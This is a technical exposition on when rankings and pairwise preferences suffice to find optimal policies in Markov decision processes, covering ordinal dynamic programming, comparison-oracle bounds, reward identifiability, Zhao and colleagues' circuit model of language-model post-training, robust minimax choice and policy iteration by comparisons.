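Working backwards saves so many comparisons because two continuations need to be compared only once, whatever the beginning. This works only if the ranking of continuations doesn't depend on what came before. Rankings by return always meet this condition, because of the identity above, but people's preferences may not.

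Suppose a diner first chooses fish or steak and then white or red wine. The state at the second choice records only that the wine is due, not which dish the diner chose. The diner ranks the four dinners from best to worst: steak with red, fish with white, fish with red, steak with white.

The algorithm starts with the wine and must pair both options with the same dish to compare them. If it picks fish, white beats red, so it stores white. It then compares fish with white to steak with white, fish wins, and it returns fish with white. It never compares steak with red, the best dinner, to anything. It would have found that dinner if it had picked steak for the first comparison.

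No reward function on these states and actions fits the diner's ranking, because red would need a higher reward than white for the steak dinners and a lower one for the fish dinners. The complete ranking still has a best trajectory, and a policy that orders steak and then red produces it. A knockout over all four dinners would find this trajectory, so the ranking contains enough information even though the shortcut fails.

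One repair is to let the state record the dish. The algorithm then asks about wine once after fish and once after steak, compares the two winners, and gets the right dinner. In general, a state that records the entire past always satisfies the condition, but this can use up the whole saving. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are $4^t$ possible pasts at time $t$, each of which needs 3 comparisons:

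$$\sum_{t=0}^{9} 3 \cdot 4^t = 4^{10} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575.$$

That is exactly the cost of the knockout. Working backwards is cheap only to the extent that different pasts lead to the same state.

Ties can cause a less obvious failure. Suppose a passenger judges a ride by its worst moment. The first leg is either rough, at −5, or smooth, at 0, and both legs lead to a junction where one road has a worst moment of −3 and the other −4. If the algorithm compares the roads with the rough leg before each, the worst moment is −5 either way and the passenger reports a tie. The algorithm may then keep the −4 road and combine it with the smooth leg, although a ride with a worst moment of −3 was available. A bad first leg can hide the passenger's preference between the roads, though it never reverses it. Comparing the roads on their own would have avoided the mistake.

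### Ordinal dynamic programming

Dynamic programming methods solve a problem with many stages by working backwards. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave conditions on the preferences under which working backwards still leads to an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten also described the procedure as a dialogue in which, at each stage, a computer presents a set of alternatives and the decision maker picks the best. The intended uses included public projects that run over several periods, where a simple cost or benefit function is inadequate.

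Sobel's work on ordinal dynamic programming followed in 1975 and covered tasks without a last step. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* later generalised several of Sobel's results.

In this literature the requirement on preferences is called monotonicity, and it is easy to get wrong. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* re-examined Kao's procedure for planning a round trip under uncertainty and traced a flaw in it to a short-sighted reading of the monotonicity condition, but still considered the procedure a useful rule of thumb. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a doctoral thesis, found the conditions that guarantee monotonicity fairly restrictive in practice. Its alternative allows a separate preference relation for each state instead of a single overall one.

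*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) lets both the environment and the policy depend on the full history, not just the current state. It also shows when a policy with limited memory, such as one that sees only the current state, can be optimal after every history that can occur. For preferences that satisfy the paper's basic conditions, the requirement is that histories of equal length that look the same to the policy share at least one best action. The dinner example fails this requirement because white is best after fish and red is best after steak. Ordering steak and then red is still the best plan from the start, but a diner who somehow ended up with fish would get red, which is the wrong wine.

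Working backwards through states requires slightly more than one action that is best after every history leading to a given state. It uses one of these histories to represent the rest, so any action that is best or tied for best after that history must also be best after the others.

### Finding the best feasible set

A trajectory in a task with $H$ steps is also a set: the set of its steps, each labelled with its time, state and action. Its return is the sum of one number per element. This makes the search for the best trajectory a case of a more general problem. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, study a collection of $n$ elements with unknown weights and a family $\mathcal F$ of feasible subsets, such as the routes through a network. An algorithm may ask which of two feasible sets has the lower total weight, and it has to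 find the lightest one. (For returns, we can take the weights to be the discounted rewards with the sign reversed.)

Their main theorem covers every family of feasible sets, however irregular. The number of comparisons needed is at most of the order of

$$n \log^2 n \cdot \log |\mathcal F|,$$

which is roughly $n^2$ up to logarithmic factors, since a collection of $n$ elements has only $2^n$ subsets.

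The algorithm behind this bound draws a random sample of feasible sets and sorts it using comparisons. It then discards every other set that, given the sorted sample, can't be lighter than the sample's lightest set. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining sets. Discarding sets requires no further comparisons because weights add up. Swapping one element for another changes the total weight by the same amount in every set that allows the swap, so one comparison settles many others. Backward induction uses the same kind of inference when it applies a comparison of two continuations to every beginning.

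For the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, however, the general theorem does not help. There are 800 possible elements and $4^{10}$ action sequences. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant factor ignored, the formula gives about 1.5 million comparisons, which is more than the knockout needs. At 20 steps, the formula gives about 7 million, while the knockout needs more than a trillion and backward induction needs at most 1,200. The theorem is useful for families that lack the step-by-step structure of a Markov decision process.

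Few comparisons don't guarantee a fast computation. Some families correspond to problems for which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists even when the weights are known, and there the running time can be exponential. For several classic problems, Cohen-Addad and colleagues give algorithms that are economical in both respects:

| Problem | Comparisons, in order of magnitude | Running time |
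|---|---|---|
| Any family of $n$ elements | $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors | Can be exponential |
| Cheapest spanning tree, $n$ edges | $n \log n$ | $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Cheapest bipartite matching, $n$ edges | $n^4$ | $n^4$ |
| Shortest path, $n$ nodes | $n^3$ | $n^3$ |
| Smallest cut in an unweighted graph, $n$ nodes | $n$, up to logarithmic factors | $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors |

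(A spanning tree connects all the nodes of a network without any loops, a bipartite matching pairs members of two groups, and a cut splits a network in two. The algorithm for cuts uses randomness and succeeds with high probability.)

The path algorithm resembles backward induction but works forwards from the start, keeping the shortest known route to each node for each number of steps. To compare two routes to the same node, it adds the same ending to both to make each a complete route from start to destination. The shared ending then cancels. With a discount, this works only if both routes have the same number of steps, because otherwise the ending would count for more after the route with fewer steps. Some comparisons involve routes that visit a node more than once, which is allowed in a Markov decision process because trajectories may revisit states.

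The spanning-tree algorithm uses the same idea. To find which of two edges on the same cycle has the lower weight, it constructs two trees that differ only in those edges and obtains a comparison of the trees.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues also give an algorithm that works from guesses at the weights. It computes the best set under its current guess, together with a short list of feasible sets whose order, if correct, would prove that set optimal. It then asks for comparisons along the list. If the answers confirm the order, the algorithm stops. An answer that contradicts the order rules out the current guess and a whole region of others. The algorithm runs in polynomial time whenever such lists can be computed quickly, which they show is possible for perfect matchings between two groups of equal size in which any pair is allowed.

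Nearly all of these savings depend on choosing each question based on earlier answers. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that for cuts in weighted graphs, any algorithm that chooses all its questions in advance needs exponentially many in the worst case. So a developer who collects all the comparisons before analyzing any can't count on a few hundred being enough, even if every outcome is certain and every answer is correct.

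## Comparing trajectories when outcomes are random

When an action can lead to several outcomes, a policy produces a distribution over trajectories from each starting state. Choosing between policies then means weighing the chance of a better trajectory against the chance of a worse one. That depends on how much better or worse the trajectories are, and a ranking only gives their order.

### The safe-or-risky choice

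In the one-decision example, the safe action gives a reward of $b$ and the risky one gives 0.5 on average. The risky action is better by 0.2 when $b = 0.3$, and the safe one is better by 0.2 when $b = 0.7$. But the person ranks the three runs in the same order in both cases, with the win first, the safe run second and the loss last.

Running more episodes doesn't help an algorithm tell the two cases apart, because the person comparing the results keeps giving the same three answers.

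We can calculate what this ignorance costs. Let the agent take the risky action with probability $p$. Its loss, compared with the best action, is

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac12 - b\right) \text{ if } b < \tfrac12, \qquad p\left(b - \tfrac12\right) \text{ if } b > \tfrac12.$$

An agent that always takes the safe action loses almost 0.5 when $b$ is close to 0, and one that always takes the risky action loses almost 0.5 when $b$ is close to 1. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin halves both losses, so the loss never exceeds 0.25, and no other value of $p$ gives a smaller maximum loss. This maximum is still a quarter of the difference between the best run and the worst.

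The possible loss depends on the probability $q$ that the risky action wins. The threshold for $b$ moves to $q$, and the best mix takes the risky action with probability $q$. Its loss stays below $q(1-q)$, which is small when the outcome is nearly certain. For $q = 0.9$, the bound is only 0.09.

### Two theorems about what comparisons leave open

Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues gives limits on which changes to the reward can go undetected when a person compares trajectory fragments without noise. In every Markov decision process, the fragment order stays the same if we multiply all rewards by a positive number or alter the rewards of impossible steps. Apart from changes to impossible steps, any undetected change must keep the rewards in the same order and keep zeros at zero. This is because a fragment can be a single step or empty. Comparing single steps with each other reveals the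 order of their rewards, and comparing them with an empty fragment reveals which rewards are positive, negative or zero.

Some environments reach the lower limit, where positive scaling is the only undetected change to the rewards of possible steps. One example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the second action once ties with taking the first action twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. (The last equation of the published proof mistakenly swaps the two actions.) Other environments reach the upper limit. If the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of 0, changing the first reward to any other positive number leaves the fragment order the same.

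That second environment has only one action, so it involves no decision. The safe-or-risky example does involve a decision and has the same limitation. Every fragment in it returns $b$, 1 or 0, so comparing fragments gives the same results for $b = 0.3$ as for $b = 0.7$.

Theorem 3.11 concerns complete runs from a starting state. It names three kinds of change that never affect their order: potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states, positive scaling, and changes to unreachable transitions. None of these affects which policies are optimal from the start. If the list were complete, the trajectory order would therefore suffice in every environment. But raising $b$ from 0.3 to 0.7 also goes undetected, and it isn't on the list, because shaping and scaling keep the safe run at the same relative position between the loss and the win. (The same list is complete for preferences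 over lotteries, which is why they can supply what the order lacks.)

Skalse and colleagues (2023) say that their theorem is only a bound and leave the exact list to future work. They also say it is unclear whether positive scaling is, in any environment, the only monotone change that preserves the order of complete runs. Such an environment exists. It has a single state and three actions, with rewards 0, 1 and $1 + \gamma$. A run that earns $1 + \gamma$ on its first step and then nothing ties with a run that earns 1 on each of its first two steps and then nothing. A monotone change that keeps zero at zero must preserve this tie, so it can only be a scaling.

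Two reward functions order complete runs the same way exactly when the returns under one are a strictly increasing function of the returns under the other. In the safe-or-risky example, every such function corresponds to some reward function, because each run has its own reward. In the three-action example, the same rewards appear in many different runs, so most increasing functions of the return don't correspond to any reward function. The order of runs suffices when the environment restricts these functions enough, which happens in at least three situations.

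### Only two possible returns

If every run has either a high return $H$ or a low return $L$, the expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = L + (H - L)\,P_\pi(\text{high}).$$

The person's comparisons identify the good runs, and the algorithm maximises the probability of getting one. For example, suppose a delivery either makes its deadline or doesn't, and payment is due at the deadline. A route that makes the deadline 80% of the time is better than one that makes it 70% of the time, whatever the delivery is worth.

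If the payment comes on arrival instead, an early delivery has a higher discounted return than a late one, so there are more than two possible returns. The order is still enough, provided it shows which steps earn the payment. Weng (2011) proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* that if each step's reward is either 0 or some number $r$, replacing $r$ with any other number of the same sign leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it only scales the rewards.

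Knowing that one of the values is zero matters here. Rewards of 1 and 2 have the same order as rewards of −2 and −1, but an agent that can end the task at any time should continue under the first pair and stop immediately under the second. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, extends the result to any two values but warns that it fails when a task can reach a state where the agent no longer acts.

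### A policy that is better at every rank

Let the possible returns be $g_1 > g_2 > \dots > g_n$. We can write the expected return of a policy as the worst return plus a sum over the gaps between neighbouring returns:

$$J(\pi) = g_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (g_k - g_{k+1})\,P_\pi(\text{one of the best } k \text{ returns}).$$

A ranking of trajectories shows which of two returns is higher, but not by how much. If, for every $k$, one policy is at least as likely as another to achieve one of the $k$ highest returns, then its expected return is at least as high. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

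Suppose two actions lead to a win, a middling result or a loss with these probabilities:

| | Win | Middling | Loss | Win or middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Action B | 40% | 35% | 25% | 75% |

Action A is more likely to win and less likely to lose. If a win returns 1, a middling result $b$ and a loss 0, A's advantage in expected return is $0.1(1-b) + 0.05b$. This lies between 0.05 and 0.1 for every $b$ from 0 to 1, so an algorithm can choose A without knowing $b$.

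The safe and risky actions fail this test. The risky action is more likely to lead to a win (50% against 0%), but the safe action is more likely to avoid a loss (100% against 50%).

If the returns can take any values in the given order, dominance is also necessary. If a policy has a lower chance than some rival of reaching the best $k$ returns, the rival has a higher expected return when the gap just below the $k$-th return is large enough relative to the other gaps. So the order guarantees that a policy is optimal only if that policy dominates every other. This is a strong requirement, and Weng, who applies the same condition to counts of rewards, finds that it leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

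### Rewards that recur

In a version of the example that never ends, the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and later payments shrink by a discount factor $\gamma$. The best action still depends on whether $b$ exceeds ½, but the person can now compare runs that contain any sequence of the payments $b$, 1 and 0.

This lets an algorithm measure $b$. Have the person compare two runs. One has a safe payment followed by losses for ever, so its return is $b$. The other has a loss first and then wins at some chosen set $T$ of later steps, so its return is

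$$\sum_{t \in T} \gamma^t,$$

which the algorithm can compute. The later wins work like weights on a balance. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the available weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A comparison with a single win at the next step shows whether $b$ is above or below ½, and that already settles the optimal action. Further comparisons give $b$ to any accuracy, one binary digit at a time.

For any discount of at least ½, the weights can match every $b$ between 0 and 1. Go through them from the heaviest down and use each one that doesn't take the total above $b$. When we leave out a weight $\gamma^t$, the amount still missing is less than $\gamma^t$. The lighter weights add up to

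$$\gamma^{t+1} + \gamma^{t+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is at least $\gamma^t$ exactly when $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$. The lighter weights can therefore always make up the difference, and the total converges to $b$.

With a smaller discount factor, the possible totals have gaps. For $\gamma = 0.4$, the weights are 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on. A total is at least 0.4 if it includes the largest weight and at most about 0.267 otherwise. No set of later wins has a total between those numbers, so these comparisons can't separate $b = 0.30$ from $b = 0.35$.

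Adding later wins to both runs can close some of the gaps. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a loss followed by wins at steps 1 and 3 is better than a safe payment followed by a win at step 2 if $0.464 > b + 0.16$, that is, if $b < 0.304$, so this comparison separates 0.30 from 0.35. The difference in value between the wins added to each run can match every $b$ up to ½ as long as the wins at all steps after any given step are together worth at least half as much as a win at that step, which holds for $\gamma \ge \tfrac13$. For $b$ above ½, the person can compare a win with a safe payment instead, and the algorithm measures $1 - b$.

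When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one third, even this fails. With $\gamma = 0.3$, everything after a given step can change a run's value by at most $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ of what a win at that step is worth. If $b$ is 0.45 or 0.55, any two different payments differ by at least 0.45, so the first step at which two runs differ always decides which is better, as the first differing letter orders words in a dictionary. Both values of $b$ therefore give the same order of all runs, but the risky action is optimal for 0.45 and the safe one for 0.55.

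The method depends on the rewards occurring in many combinations. In the original example, the task ends after one payment, so there is no sequence of later wins to compare with $b$.

Whether preference feedback suffices also depends on whether it compares runs or single rewards. Weng describes a task with two states and a discount of ½. In the first state, a cautious action earns a small reward and stays there, while a bold action earns a big reward but has a 50% chance of leading to the second state, where the agent earns nothing for one step and then returns. The bold action is best when the big and small rewards are 2 and 1, but the cautious action is best when they are 10 and 9. The rewards have the same order in both cases, so ranking them can't identify the best action. Comparing runs can distinguish the cases. Being cautious forever returns 2 in the first case and 18 in the second,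 while one bold step, an unlucky detour and caution from then on returns 2.5 and 14.5. A person would therefore prefer the run with the bold step in the first case and the cautious run in the second.

### When the agent cannot tell situations apart

The difficulty can remain even when actions have deterministic outcomes. For example, two equally likely situations may look identical to the agent. The safe action gives a reward of $b$ in both. The other action always gives 1 in one situation and 0 in the other.

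What the agent can't observe has the same effect as chance. A person who can tell the two situations apart can rank the actions in each, and an agent that could also tell them apart would always be right to follow those rankings. This agent can't, so it must act the same way in both situations and weigh a gain of $1 - b$ in one against a loss of $b$ in the other. The better action again depends on whether $b$ exceeds ½, but the rankings are the same for $b = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$.

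Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as an agent of this kind. They assume that a pretrained model contains a fixed set of ways to answer queries, which they call circuits. Post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text, changes only which circuit handles which query. The model turns a query into an internal representation and picks a circuit based on that representation, possibly at random, so it has to treat queries with the same representation alike. The goal is to maximise the average utility of the answers over all queries. For every query, the algorithm learns the complete, error-free ranking of the circuits' answers, but not their utilities.

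They compare this to an election in which the queries are the voters and the circuits are the candidates. Each query ranks the circuits by the utility of their answers. Queries that share a representation form an electoral district, which gets a single winner or a lottery over winners. Post-training redraws the districts, within the limits of what the model can represent, and chooses a candidate for each.

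Their introductory example has three queries, three circuits and a model that can't distinguish any of the queries. These utilities fit it:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Circuit C is the best choice by a clear margin, although it doesn't come first on any query. The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Under this rule, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so A wins. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found standard training on human preferences to be equivalent to the Borda count.

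A better voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because replacing all three values of 0.9 with 0.1 makes A the best circuit without changing the rankings. This is the same choice between a safe and a risky action as before, with C as the safe action and A as a risky one that wins two times out of three.

### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

Theorem 3.3, the source of the square-root loss mentioned at the start, extends this from one contrived model to all models of the assumed kind. Let $\mathcal S_0$ be the model's set of circuits. Whatever the algorithm, some utility function gives

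$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best reachable model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}} \ge \Omega\left(\sqrt{|\mathcal S_0|}\right),$$

provided that queries vastly outnumber both circuits and representations. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". The result holds even when the utilities of the circuits add up to 1 for every query, so a few queries with enormous stakes can't be the explanation. (A related theorem covers one form of noisy labels.)

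The proof constructs a utility function that punishes whatever the algorithm does. With 100 circuits, and constant factors ignored, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Divide the queries into 10 groups in such a way that every representation the model could learn contains a similar share of each group. A random division does this with high probability when there are enough queries.
2. Let each group rank its own favourite circuit first and all other circuits in one fixed order. The algorithm sees these rankings and commits to a model.
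3. For each representation, at least one of the 10 favourites gets a probability of 10% or less. Let the group that favours this circuit gain a utility of nearly 1 from it and almost nothing from the others.
4. Let all remaining queries gain about 0.01 from every circuit, with tiny differences that respect their rankings.

The trained model gets about $\tfrac1{10} \cdot \tfrac1{10} = 0.01$ from the high-stakes queries and another 0.01 from the rest. A model that sent each representation to the neglected circuit would get a little over 0.1, about five times as much. The rankings contained no information about which group had the high stakes.

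The full version of the theorem also shows when the problem goes away. Let $n$ be the number of queries, $z$ the number of representations, and $L$ the logarithm of the number of ways in which the model could learn to assign queries to representations. The guaranteed factor is then of the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S_0|}$ or of the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

$$\frac{n}{z + \sqrt{n\,(z + L)}}.$$

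With a million queries, 100 representations and a value of 9,900 for $L$, the ratio is about 10, so circuits beyond the first hundred no longer raise the guaranteed factor. If there are as many representations as queries, as there are for a policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, the ratio falls below 1 and the theorem guarantees no loss.

### How well this describes real training

The theorem's relevance depends on how accurately it describes post-training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate what post-training does. They argue that it mostly redirects existing abilities, citing studies in which reinforcement learning on a single example worked well, training on flawed chains of reasoning still helped, and base models already showed reasoning behaviour.

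They also ran their own experiments on backtracking, where a model stops partway through an answer to check or revise its work. They see backtracking as a real-life example of circuit C because it is useful across many problems but wastes time on each easy one. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and the vast majority served no purpose. This fits the claim that the model can't predict which problems need backtracking.

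Another experiment used 50 questions from mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, with two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions.

This experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't test the theorem. The judge was a language model rather than a person. More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct, which excludes the cases where backtracking is worthwhile because it corrects a wrong answer. An annotator comparing a right answer with a wrong one would presumably choose the right one. Whether ordinary preference training suppresses backtracking overall depends on how often each kind of pair occurs, which the experiment doesn't measure.

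The setup also assumes that the model chooses a way of answering before it starts, but a real model writes step by step and can detect halfway through that a problem is harder than it looked. The theorem is about the worst case. Its utility function depends on the trained model's choices, so the square root describes how large the loss can be for some objective but doesn't estimate the loss in a typical training run.

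Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies. Annotators could report a tie unless one answer is much better, which helps if success is close to all-or-nothing, a version of the case with only two possible returns. Or developers could collect a little cardinal data, such as flags on especially bad answers. Citing a result from voting theory, they say that asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to $\log^2|\mathcal S_0|$ keeps the loss within a constant factor.

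### Choosing robustly among the remaining rewards

A developer who has only ordinal comparisons can still limit the damage with the worst-case rule of Lazzati and Metelli. Each comparison becomes a constraint on the reward: if the person prefers run 2 to run 1, the return of run 1 can't be higher. The policy to choose is the one that attains the minimum in

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\ \left[J_r^\star - J_r(\pi)\right],$$

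where $\mathcal R$ is the set of remaining rewards and $J_r^\star$ is the highest expected return under $r$. In the safe-or-risky example this gives the even mix, with its limit of 0.25. Picking any compatible $b$ and optimising for it leads to a fixed action in almost every case, and doubles the limit.

In the driving simulation, the robust estimate of the difference between the two policies was 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64, again twice as much.

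Partial knowledge helps a good deal. If the algorithm knows that $b$ lies between $l$ and $h$, with ½ somewhere in between, the best mix and its worst-case loss are

$$p = \frac{\tfrac12 - l}{h - l}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\left(\tfrac12 - l\right)\left(h - \tfrac12\right)}{h - l}.$$

If $b$ is only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.9, the agent takes the risky action one time in five and loses at most 0.08. In the endless version of the example with $\gamma = 0.3$, comparisons of runs can't determine $b$ exactly when it is near ½, but they narrow it to between 3/7 and 4/7. An agent that chooses each action half the time then loses at most 1/28, or about 0.036, per decision.

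The robust policy may not be optimal for any of the remaining rewards except a borderline one. The even mix is worse than the best fixed action for every $b$ other than ½. The robust approach also guards against the worst reward even when that reward is implausible. Lazzati and Metelli choose it because they assume no probabilities over rewards. A developer who has such probabilities could calculate the average value of $b$ and act on that. The minimisation can also be hard to compute, depending on the feedback and the task, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm doesn't cover the search for a policy.

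### Criteria that need only an order

The other response is to replace highest expected return with a standard for which the order does determine the best policy. Weng studies two such standards for tasks in which only the order of the single-step rewards is known. Both judge a policy by how often it receives each reward, with later rewards counted less. The same ideas apply to complete runs.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls; for the median, that share is half. Maximising a quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, so revising the value of an extreme outcome doesn't change the best policy. Weng proves that for any initial state, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal by this standard, and gives methods to find one with linear programming.

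Ignoring extreme outcomes is also a weakness of the median. If the risky action wins 60% of the time, its median outcome is a win, so the median favours it over the safe action for every $b$. With $b = 0.9$, choosing the risky action gives up 0.3 in expected return. A more cautious developer might maximise the lower quartile instead. For the risky action this is a loss, so the agent always plays safe, even if $b = 0.05$ and playing safe gives up 0.55. The median is also unaffected by how bad a medical error is if the error happens on only one prompt in three.

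The other standard scores a policy by the probability that a random reward from it is at least as good as a random reward from a fixed reference distribution. The reference could be a path that people consider acceptable for a robot crossing dangerous ground, or a strong human's recorded games for a computer player in a strategy game. The calculation is easy because each reward can be replaced by the share of the reference distribution that is no better than it, and any standard method can then maximise the expected total.

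These numbers have to come from somewhere, though. Let the reference consist of wins, safe payments and losses with shares $w$, $s$ and $l$. A loss then has the value $l$, a safe payment $l + s$, and a win 1. On the scale from loss to win, the safe payment sits at

$$\frac{s}{s + w}.$$

Choosing the reference is therefore the same as choosing $b$. A reference with 30% safe payments and 70% wins makes $b$ equal to 0.3 and the risky action optimal. Reversing the shares makes $b$ equal to 0.7 and the safe action optimal. Using an existing policy as the reference is no more neutral. Always playing safe sets $b$ to 1 and always taking the risk sets it to 0, so each policy is optimal when it is the reference. This happens because the formula counts a tie as a success. If a tie counted as half a success, both references would set $b$ to ½ and make the two actions equally good. Weng concedes that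 this approach replaces the difficulty of setting the rewards with that of picking a reference.

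## Comparing policies and lotteries

In the safe-or-risky example, the order of trajectories isn't enough to find the optimal policy because no single run shows how the risky action does on average. A single comparison between the two policies is enough. If the person prefers always playing safe to always taking the risk, $b$ is above ½ and the safe action is optimal.

The policy order is enough in every fixed environment, because the top-ranked policy is optimal. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so an algorithm could find one by running a knockout tournament among all $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. But 20 states and 4 actions already give about 1.1 trillion policies, and it is harder to find an optimal one with far fewer comparisons.

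### Improving a policy one action at a time

Policy iteration by comparisons changes a policy one action at a time and keeps the changes that the person prefers. To see when this works, take a policy $\pi$ with values $V_\pi$ and advantages $A_\pi$, and follow a run of some other policy $\pi'$. Along that run,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[R_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)\right] = G - V_\pi(s_0).$$

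This is potential shaping with $V_\pi$ as the potential, so everything cancels except the value of the starting state. Averaged over the next state, each bracket equals the advantage $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Averaging over all runs of $\pi'$ therefore gives the performance-difference formula:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s D_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $D_{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under $\pi'$, with later visits discounted.

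Now let $\pi$ be deterministic, and let $\pi'$ differ from it only by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantages in all other states are zero, so

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = D_{\pi'}(s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Changing a policy's action in a single state $s$ raises the expected return exactly when the new action has a positive advantage and the policy reaches $s$. The old and new policies act alike until they first reach $s$, so either both reach it or neither does. If they do, comparing them reveals the sign of the new action's advantage.

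The simplest search starts with any deterministic policy and tries changing the action in one state at a time. It adopts a change whenever the person prefers the changed policy, and stops when no single change helps. If every state can be a starting state, the final policy is optimal. Each adopted change raises the expected return, so no policy repeats, and the search must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies. When it ends, no action in any state has a positive advantage, so by the performance-difference formula, no other policy has a higher expected return.

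Without that condition, the search can stop too early. In the earlier task with two decisions, stopping returns 1, going and then turning left returns 1.8, and going and then turning right returns 0. Suppose the search starts with the policy "stop, and turn right in the second state". Changing "stop" to "go" lowers the return from 1 to 0. Changing "right" to "left" produces a tie, because a policy that stops never reaches the second state. Neither change alone raises the return, so the search stops, even though making both would raise it to 1.8.

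Comparisons of policies can supply the missing information. For example, the person can prefer "go, then left" to "go, then right". In general, the algorithm constructs plans that follow some policy until it first reaches $s$, take a candidate action once, and follow $\pi$ from the next step on. Two plans that differ only in the candidate action are identical up to the arrival in $s$, so the person's preference between them shows which action is better when $\pi$ follows. The state must include whether the agent has already visited $s$, just as it included time in the backward search. The person doesn't need to compare actions in states that no policy can reach.

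### How many rounds the search takes

These one-off changes let the algorithm find the best action in each state, given the current policy, with at most $|A|-1$ comparisons. It can then switch all states at once, as in the policy iteration for deterministic environments.

Each round multiplies the policy's largest shortfall from the optimal values by at most $\gamma$. The new policy does at least as well as taking the best action now and following the old policy afterwards, which would delay the old policy's shortfall by one step and so discount it by $\gamma$.

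We can use this to bound the number of rounds. Let $m$ be the largest amount by which an action of the first policy falls short of an optimal action, and let $s$ be a state where the shortfall is $m$.

1. Discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the first policy's total shortfall is at most $m/(1-\gamma)$ from any state.
2. After $k$ rounds, the shortfall is at most $\gamma^k m/(1-\gamma)$.
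3. Any policy that still takes the same action in $s$ has a shortfall of at least $m$ from there.
4. Once $\gamma^k$ is below $1-\gamma$, the action has therefore disappeared from $s$ for good.

There are at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ inferior actions to eliminate. With a discount of 0.9, eliminating each one takes at most 22 rounds, so an MDP with 20 states and 4 actions needs at most $60 \cdot 22 = 1{,}320$ rounds. At 60 comparisons per round, that is about 79,000 comparisons, instead of a trillion.

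Ye proved in 2011 that, for a fixed discount, policy iteration finishes in a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Such bounds still hold when the algorithm is given only the order, because they don't depend on the size of the rewards. The algorithm needs only the signs of the advantages when each state has two actions, but with more actions it also needs the ranking within each state, which the one-off changes provide.

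Some versions of policy iteration switch only the action with the largest advantage anywhere in the environment. Directly comparing two changes in different states doesn't identify this action, because the comparison also depends on how likely the agent is to reach each state and how soon. The algorithm has access to the transition probabilities, so it can compensate by making the change in the more accessible state with a lower probability. If it instead accepts any improvement, one at a time, the argument above limits the number of improvements only to the number of policies.

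A more general route ignores the steps of the task. Expected return is a weighted sum of discounted visits to each pair of state and action, with the average rewards as unknown weights, so each policy is a point in a space with $|S||A|$ dimensions. For any finite set of points $P$ and any unknown weights, Cohen-Addad and colleagues need at most the order of

$$k \log k \cdot \log |P|$$

comparisons to find the best point. The number $k$, the conic dimension, measures roughly how many comparisons can be informative before the rest follow from them. For the trillion policies above, $\log_2 |P|$ is only 40. However, $k$ depends on the set of points, and the theorem yields definite bounds for points whose coordinates have short descriptions.

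Finding an optimal policy can also be written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (2026) shows that a modest number of comparisons between optimal solutions can recover the objective of a packing linear program, which fits items into limited capacities. The linear program for a Markov decision process doesn't have this form, because how often one state is visited depends on how often others are. The paper leaves general linear programs to future work.

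### What the policy order reveals about the reward

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the earlier statement that only potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling preserve the policy order (Theorem 2.6). The theorem assumes that every state is reachable.

We can see why the theorem holds by mixing policies. For any mixture of two policies, a single randomised policy has the same average visits, and therefore the same expected return. Suppose two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank all policies in the same way, and some policy ties with a 30–70 mixture of the best and the worst policy under $R_1$. It must tie with the same mixture under $R_2$. Every policy thus keeps its relative position between worst and best, which means that

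$$J_2(\pi) = c\,J_1(\pi) + k$$

for some positive $c$ and some constant $k$.

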